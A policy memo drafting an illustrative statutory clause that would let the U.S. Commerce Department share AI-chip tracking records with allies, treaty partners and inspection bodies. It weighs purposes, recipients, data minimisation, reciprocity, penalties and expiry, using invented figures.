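It is probably too late to add the sharing clause to this year's defence bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives printed on 8 December, because leaders rarely reopen a bill at that stage. But a year's delay might not matter much. If that bill contains the mandate with its June deadlines and becomes law in December 2026, Commerce must propose rules by about September 2027 and finish them by December 2027. So next year's defence bill should come up for a vote at about the time the first data arrive.

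### Purposes

> *Illustration.* **(A)** The Secretary may share information under this paragraph only to detect or investigate the diversion of covered products, to prevent an attack on a site that holds them, or to check whether a party is complying with a qualifying agreement.

A single broad purpose such as "national security" would let BIS justify almost any transfer, and a recipient's promise to use a file only for that purpose would barely restrict what it could do with the file. A broad purpose would, however, be shorter and would cover emergencies that nobody foresaw.

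The last purpose on the list is the most important to include. The amendment is about finding illegally diverted chips, so without that purpose a company could argue that Congress never meant BIS to collect its data for a treaty.

### Recipients

> *Illustration.* **(B)** The Secretary may share with (i) a government, other than a destination of concern, that the Secretary and the Secretary of State have listed by rule; (ii) the authority that another party to a qualifying agreement has named; and (iii) an international organization that a qualifying agreement makes responsible for inspections. A "qualifying agreement" is one in force for the United States that requires its parties to disclose AI computing capacity, lists what each must supply, and binds every recipient to secrecy. The Secretary may share information on covered products with a destination of concern only under a qualifying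 agreement. This paragraph does not otherwise limit any power to share.

**Allies only** is the easiest option to pass and meets the most urgent need, catching smugglers. A published list also avoids arguments over who counts as an "ally or partner", which the investment laws leave undefined. The list could include Malaysia, for example, which is not a formal ally but has asked for help.

**Any party to an agreement** is the option a rival would need, and it follows the model of tax law.

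An international body could receive the detailed files and tell the parties only whether the declarations are accurate. The rival would then not receive a list of American customers, but it might refuse to rely on the body's findings and insist on seeing the data itself.

The sentence on destinations of concern makes current law stricter. Today the Commerce Secretary could probably send chip records to a rival by signing a determination. Under this wording, the Secretary would first need an agreement.

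### Trigger

> *Illustration.* **(C)** Sharing with a listed government may begin when the first rule under this section takes effect. Sharing with any other recipient may begin 60 days after the President sends Congress the qualifying agreement and a list of the information that the United States will supply.

If the whole power took effect at once, BIS could prepare and test secure channels before an agreement required them. But opponents would ask why BIS had the power to share data with rivals before it could use that power.

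Congress could instead require a vote before BIS shares anything under an agreement. This is the strongest safeguard, but it would make the dormant power little more than a promise to consider another bill, so a rival could not count on it during negotiations.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by its own vote. Congress has to pass a law, which the President may veto. The 60 days would give Congress time to try to pass one.

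### Data covered, and how to send less

> *Illustration.* **(D)** The Secretary shall send the first of these answers, listed from least to most detailed, that serves the purpose: a yes or no about a batch; a total for a country; or a batch's identifiers, end user, site and last check. The Secretary may send usage data only if a qualifying agreement expressly requires it, and may not send the design of a security mechanism. This subparagraph authorizes disclosure for the purposes of section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act and section 1905 of title 18. It applies to information on covered products that the Secretary holds under this section or that Act, or that a company volunteered after receiving notice of this paragraph.

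The clause leaves out customs filings and Defense Production Act surveys. Including them would save officials from having to sort facts by source, but would also override two more secrecy laws and probably bring more committees into the negotiation.

A **yes-or-no answer** can often replace a site address. Suppose one of the 512 invented chips answers a landmark server in 4 milliseconds, which puts it within about 400 kilometres of the server (4 × 100). If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in China. BIS can tell a treaty partner that the chip is outside China and keep the address, the end user and the server log to itself. (Someone cheating with a microwave link, which carries signals about half as fast again as fibre, could stretch the distance to 600 kilometres. That still rules out China.)

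In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list as an advantage of remote checks that they may reveal only a chip's general location. Whether that is precise enough depends on the geography. A reading that places a chip within 400 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur does not prove that it is in Malaysia, because Singapore and part of Sumatra are also within that distance. To prove that, BIS would need more servers or an audit. It would almost certainly need an audit in Johor, a centre of Malaysia's data-centre industry just across a narrow strait from Singapore. BIS could still send only the "yes" after an audit.

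The rival has no reason to trust a "yes" from BIS. The chip's response could also be false. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can fake its location. An agreement could deal with both problems by letting the inspection body visit a random sample of batches. Suppose BIS answers "yes" for 400 batches and 40 of the answers are wrong. Inspectors who visit 20 batches at random have about an 88% chance of finding at least one wrong answer (roughly 1 − 0.9²⁰). BIS would reveal 20 addresses instead of 400.

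A **country total** protects companies less well than it seems to. Suppose the host country has 40,000 chips, split among three operators:

| Operator | Chips (invented) |
|---|---|
| A | 18,000 |
| B | 13,000 |
| C | 9,000 |

If A and B pool their figures, they get 31,000, which they can subtract from the published total to find C's exact stock. With only two operators, each could work out the other's stock alone. A rule that BIS publishes no total for fewer than, say, five operators would help, because four of them would then have to pool their figures to work out the fifth's stock.

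Monthly totals could also reveal how many chips are at a single site. If the total rises from 40,000 to 40,512 in the month that Example Cloud opens a new hall, everyone can guess how many chips the hall holds. Rounding to the nearest 5,000 would hide the change, because both totals would be reported as 40,000, but it would also hide a loss of 2,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart think that sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly run a large training job, so a treaty partner may care about differences of that size. BIS could give the inspection body the exact total and everyone else the rounded one.

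Usage data are often unnecessary. Suppose an agreement forbids any secret training run of more than 10 million chip-hours (an invented limit). The hall's 512 chips can supply at most 12,288 chip-hours a day (512 × 24), so it would need more than two years to reach the limit on its own. The rival can work this out from the number of chips, without the 71% utilization figure. But twenty linked halls of the same size could reach the limit in about 41 days, so the chip count is enough only if inspectors can check that the halls are not working together.

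For larger sites, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to have allowed a violation. The answer could again be a yes or no, although they think it would be difficult to check.

Sending less leaves fewer legal problems to solve:

| What BIS sends | What a competitor could learn | Main barrier left |
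|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on a batch | Almost nothing | BIS still needs legal authority, which (D) supplies |
| Country total | The size of the market, and one operator's stock if there are few operators | Subtraction by companies or governments |
| Identifiers, end user, site, last check | Who bought what, and from whom | Secrecy after transfer, claims for compensation, and classification if the list grows |
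| Utilization | Spare capacity and approximate revenue | All of those, plus foreign limits on collecting it |

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar order for *detecting* diversion, checking timed signals first and inspecting where something looks wrong. BIS could use that order for disclosure too, sending a batch's site only after its "yes" fails to arrive or an inspector finds a mismatch.

### Reciprocity, and the data Washington lacks

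> *Illustration.* **(E)** From the day a qualifying agreement takes effect, the Secretary shall maintain the record described in paragraph (3)(B), including covered products exported before this section became law. The Secretary may require any person with information on those products to supply it. Despite subsection (c)(6), the Secretary may require owners of covered products in the United States to report what the agreement requires the United States to declare. The Secretary may suspend sharing with a party that stops supplying comparable information, and shall suspend it after 90 days without that information.

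Making the optional record compulsory from the start, as Rehman wants, would create a sensitive list years before any treaty partner needed it. The illustration makes the record compulsory only when an agreement takes effect, though BIS might then have to build it in a hurry.

Chips already abroad would be the hardest to add. The amendment lets Commerce verify the location of a chip that "has been exported", but Commerce's power to demand information covers chips "being exported". A company could argue that it therefore need not provide information about a chip it received in 2025. Scher and Thiergart think a monitoring system should start by locating the chips at one point in time and then track them, so missing older chips would be a serious flaw. For this reason, (E) expressly mentions earlier exports.

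**Chips inside the United States are the bigger gap.** Suppose 6 million advanced American chips are in the United States and 3 million are abroad, while the rival has 2 million at home and exports none (all figures are invented). If each side declares its exports, the United States lists 3 million chips and the rival lists nothing. If each side declares the chips on its own territory, the rival lists 2 million, but the amendment gives Washington no power to find out what to list. Neither exchange is fair, and the rival would have little reason to accept the second.

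The domestic reporting power would solve this, but it is the most politically difficult part of the clause because it would turn an export law into one that also regulates American data centres. Congress could leave it out and pass it later with the agreement, which would make the first bill much easier to enact. But the United States would then need another statute before it could promise a rival a fair exchange.

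Two smaller provisions of the amendment could also disrupt an exchange of data. The first directs the Secretary to "routinely modify" which products the amendment covers. If the Secretary removed an old model of which the host country had 5,000, the declared total would fall from 40,000 to 35,000 even though no chips had moved, so an agreement should contain its own definition of covered products. The second lets the Secretary waive the mandate to protect American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Treaty partners would get no notice, and part of the record might end. Congress could provide that a waiver does not affect data owed under an agreement.

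Requiring "comparable" information allows for the different data each side holds, but it will invite arguments about what is comparable. Requiring identical data would be clearer but would bring back the unfair exchange of export data. The 90-day period prevents a late file from ending the arrangement.

### Onward use

> *Illustration.* **(F)** A recipient may use the information only for the purpose for which the Secretary sent it, and may not give it to a company, another agency or another government without the Secretary's consent. A qualifying agreement may give that consent in advance for listed entries.

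Advance consent in the agreement would let Malaysia and Singapore compare American tips about the same smuggler without a separate request each time. A complete ban on onward sharing would be simpler and would reassure companies, but it would prevent these comparisons.

Neither rule would let BIS detect whether a rival had quietly given the file to its own chipmakers. BIS could make leaks easier to trace by putting the rows in a different order in each recipient's copy. If the whole table later appeared, BIS could tell from the order whose copy it was. This would not help if someone passed on a few customers' names from memory.

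### Notice to companies and Congress

> *Illustration.* **(G)** Every licence and reporting form shall name the kinds of recipient that may receive the information. Once a year the Secretary shall tell each company what information about it went to whom, but may delay the notice while it could harm an investigation. The Secretary shall notify the appropriate congressional committees and the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations 30 days before adding a government to the list, and shall report each year the number of transfers to each recipient.

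Notifying a company before every transfer would give it the best chance to object. But it would also warn suspected smugglers, and for the inspection body's monthly list it would generate many letters that nobody would read. General notice on the form avoids both problems. A company could not tell from the form whether anyone had used the power, but it could learn that from the yearly account.

The 30-day notice to Congress matches the amendment's notice period for waivers. A waiver notice must include a detailed quantitative analysis, and a similar requirement would suit a decision to add a new recipient. The amendment lists Senate Banking, House Foreign Affairs, and House Energy and Commerce as its committees. The illustration adds Senate Foreign Relations because it handles treaties.

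### Penalties and liability

> *Illustration.* **(H)** Anyone subject to United States law who knowingly discloses this information without authority commits a crime punishable by a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. It is not a crime to tell Congress or an inspector general about a suspected false declaration. A company that proves a recipient's misuse caused it a loss may recover that loss from the United States, up to the amount Congress has appropriated for such claims. The company must first give the Secretary of State one year to seek redress.

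Keeping the Trade Secrets Act's one-year maximum sentence would be simpler, since officials already work under it. The chemical weapons statute's five-year maximum seems more suitable for a file that could expose a whole country's data centres. Neither penalty would deter a foreign official who never visits the United States, so the main sanction against a rival government is to stop sending it data.

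The exception for reporting false declarations is worth keeping even if agencies dislike it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim about AI. A broad secrecy offence could stop the only engineer who knows that a declaration omits a building from reporting it.

Making the United States pay for misuse would make sharing easier for companies to accept and give officials a reason to choose recipients carefully, but taxpayers would be insuring companies against foreign governments. Unlike the chemical weapons statute, (H) would cover misuse by a rival government as well as by inspectors, so the payouts could be much larger. The appropriation limits the payouts, but a company that lost more could still bring a constitutional claim.

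### Public release and expiry

> *Illustration.* **(I)** Information the Secretary shares under this paragraph, and information a recipient supplies in return, remains exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5.
>
> *Illustration.* **(J)** The power to share with listed governments ends on 31 December 2032 unless Congress renews it. The power to share under a qualifying agreement ends when that agreement ends. Duties of secrecy continue after either power ends.

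With (I), nobody could argue that BIS gave up the exemption by sending a file abroad. The public has an interest in knowing whether an AI agreement works, which is an argument for more openness. Congress could serve that interest by requiring BIS to publish rounded totals while keeping the companies' files secret.

An expiry date forces Congress to review how BIS has used the power. If the mandate became law in December 2026, the amendment's yearly assessments of better security mechanisms would run from about December 2028 to December 2031. If the power expired in 2032, Congress could read all of them before deciding whether to renew it.

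A fixed expiry date is a bad idea for treaty data. The law before ECRA lapsed for a time, and a similar lapse here could put the United States in breach of an agreement it had not decided to leave.

### Whether to authorize sharing this early

One objection to the clause is that naming foreign recipients would give the chip industry a stronger argument against the mandate. If Nvidia's staff privately accepted that tracking is feasible, as Newsroom America reports, then confidentiality is a stronger complaint than the industry's current one about feasibility.

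Buyers may object too. A cloud company in the host country might accept Washington seeing its chips but object if a rival of its own government could see them. Some buyers could switch to Chinese chips. Commerce could watch for this through the yearly assessment the amendment requires of how well foreign chips compete with American ones. The amendment also calls for Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, and buyers who accept sharing could get some of that benefit.

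Data can also leak from every new recipient, and BIS is poorly equipped to manage many of them. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald say would not fully close its resource gap. It would be dangerous to authorize sharing without funding secure systems and staff.

A sharing clause would make the vote harder. Senator Scott endorsed bills that Political Wire describes as restrictions on chip sales to China, and their supporters could be startled to find a provision under which China might one day receive the resulting data. Chow reported Beijing's objections to the bills, and Beijing has shown no interest in such an exchange. Congress could therefore suffer politically now for an agreement that never comes.

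The main reason to act early is that data gathered under a promise of secrecy are hard to release later. If Commerce collects records from 2028 under ECRA's confidentiality clause and Congress opens them to foreign governments in 2030, companies can complain that the terms changed after they handed over their secrets. The dispute over pesticide data in *Monsanto* involved that kind of claim.

This argument is a little weaker than it looks, because a chip's location in 2028 will interest few people in 2030, and BIS could collect fresh data under the new terms. But a company that already has its chips would get nothing in return for accepting those terms, whereas a buyer in 2028 could have accepted them as a condition of the sale. The company's contracts with its customers would also promise confidentiality it could no longer provide. The longer Congress waits, the more chips will have been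 sold without the sharing terms.

Waiting could also delay the exchange of data, as it did under the chemical weapons convention. Rehman points out that better security mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the mandate is enacted, so the technical side could be slow even without a legal delay. Scher and Thiergart add that good verification can help bring about an agreement. A rival is more likely to negotiate seriously if it can see that Washington has the legal power to keep its commitments.

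A dormant power is a sensible compromise. It gives companies notice before they hand over any data, and gives a rival nothing to leak until an agreement exists. Supporters can also truthfully say that the clause stops the Secretary from sending chip records to China on a signature alone. The clause does not remove buyers' distrust, because a cautious buyer will assume it will be used. It may also list the wrong data, since nobody yet knows what an agreement will require. Congress can limit that damage by leaving the details to the agreement and the rules.

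If even this cannot pass, BIS could warn on its forms that future law may allow sharing with foreign governments. The warning would not authorize any transfer and would protect the government less than a statute would. But it would cost almost nothing and make it harder for a company to claim later that it had expected permanent secrecy.

### The three invented requests, with and without the clause

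The table assumes that Congress has passed the June amendment and that the agreement between the United States and the rival meets the definition in (B).

| Request | Amendment alone | Amendment with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Ally's investigation of one batch | Probably lawful once the Secretary signs a determination | BIS can send all four entries without one if the ally is on the list; Example Cloud learns of it later |
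| Rival's check of the American declaration | Needs a determination for a class of records; cannot safely include volunteered utilization; records of other batches may not exist | Yes-or-no answers and totals first; a batch's site only if those are not enough; utilization only if the agreement requires it |
| Inspection body's monthly data | Needs a standing determination in a binding rule; no regular data on American sites | Monthly identifiers and sites, including American sites that the agreement covers; utilization for chosen data centres if the agreement requires it |

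The clause mainly saves the ally time. It makes the legal authority for sharing with the rival much clearer but reduces the data shared, since the rival would normally get a total and a set of yes-or-no answers instead of complete records. The inspection body gains the most, because it needs an up-to-date record, which the amendment alone does not guarantee.

If Example Cloud volunteered its utilization figure before BIS gave notice of the clause, (D) does not cover that figure, and BIS should ask for a new one instead of sending the old one. The clause also has no effect on foreign law.

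### Signs that the clause is failing

BIS, Congress and treaty partners could watch for these signs:

- **Officials still ask the Secretary to sign each transfer to a listed ally.** They do not trust the clause to protect them, or the rules under it are unclear.
- **Nearly every transfer includes site addresses.** Staff are ignoring the duty to send the least detailed answer.
- **The record is old.** If a quarter of the entries have had no check for a year, a "yes" based on them means little.
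- **BIS marks new records as closed to foreigners by default.** A good classification guide would prevent this.
- **A partner's declarations arrive late, or with less detail than the American ones,** and nobody suspends the exchange.
- **Mismatches stay open for months.** Either the partners are not answering questions, or BIS has no staff to ask them.
- **Companies stop volunteering data, or buyers cite foreign access when they choose other chips.**
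- **Competitors seem to know when a customer's chips are due for replacement.** This may be the first visible evidence of a leak.
- **The Secretary issues waiver after waiver,** so that the chips under the mandate become a shrinking part of the chips abroad.
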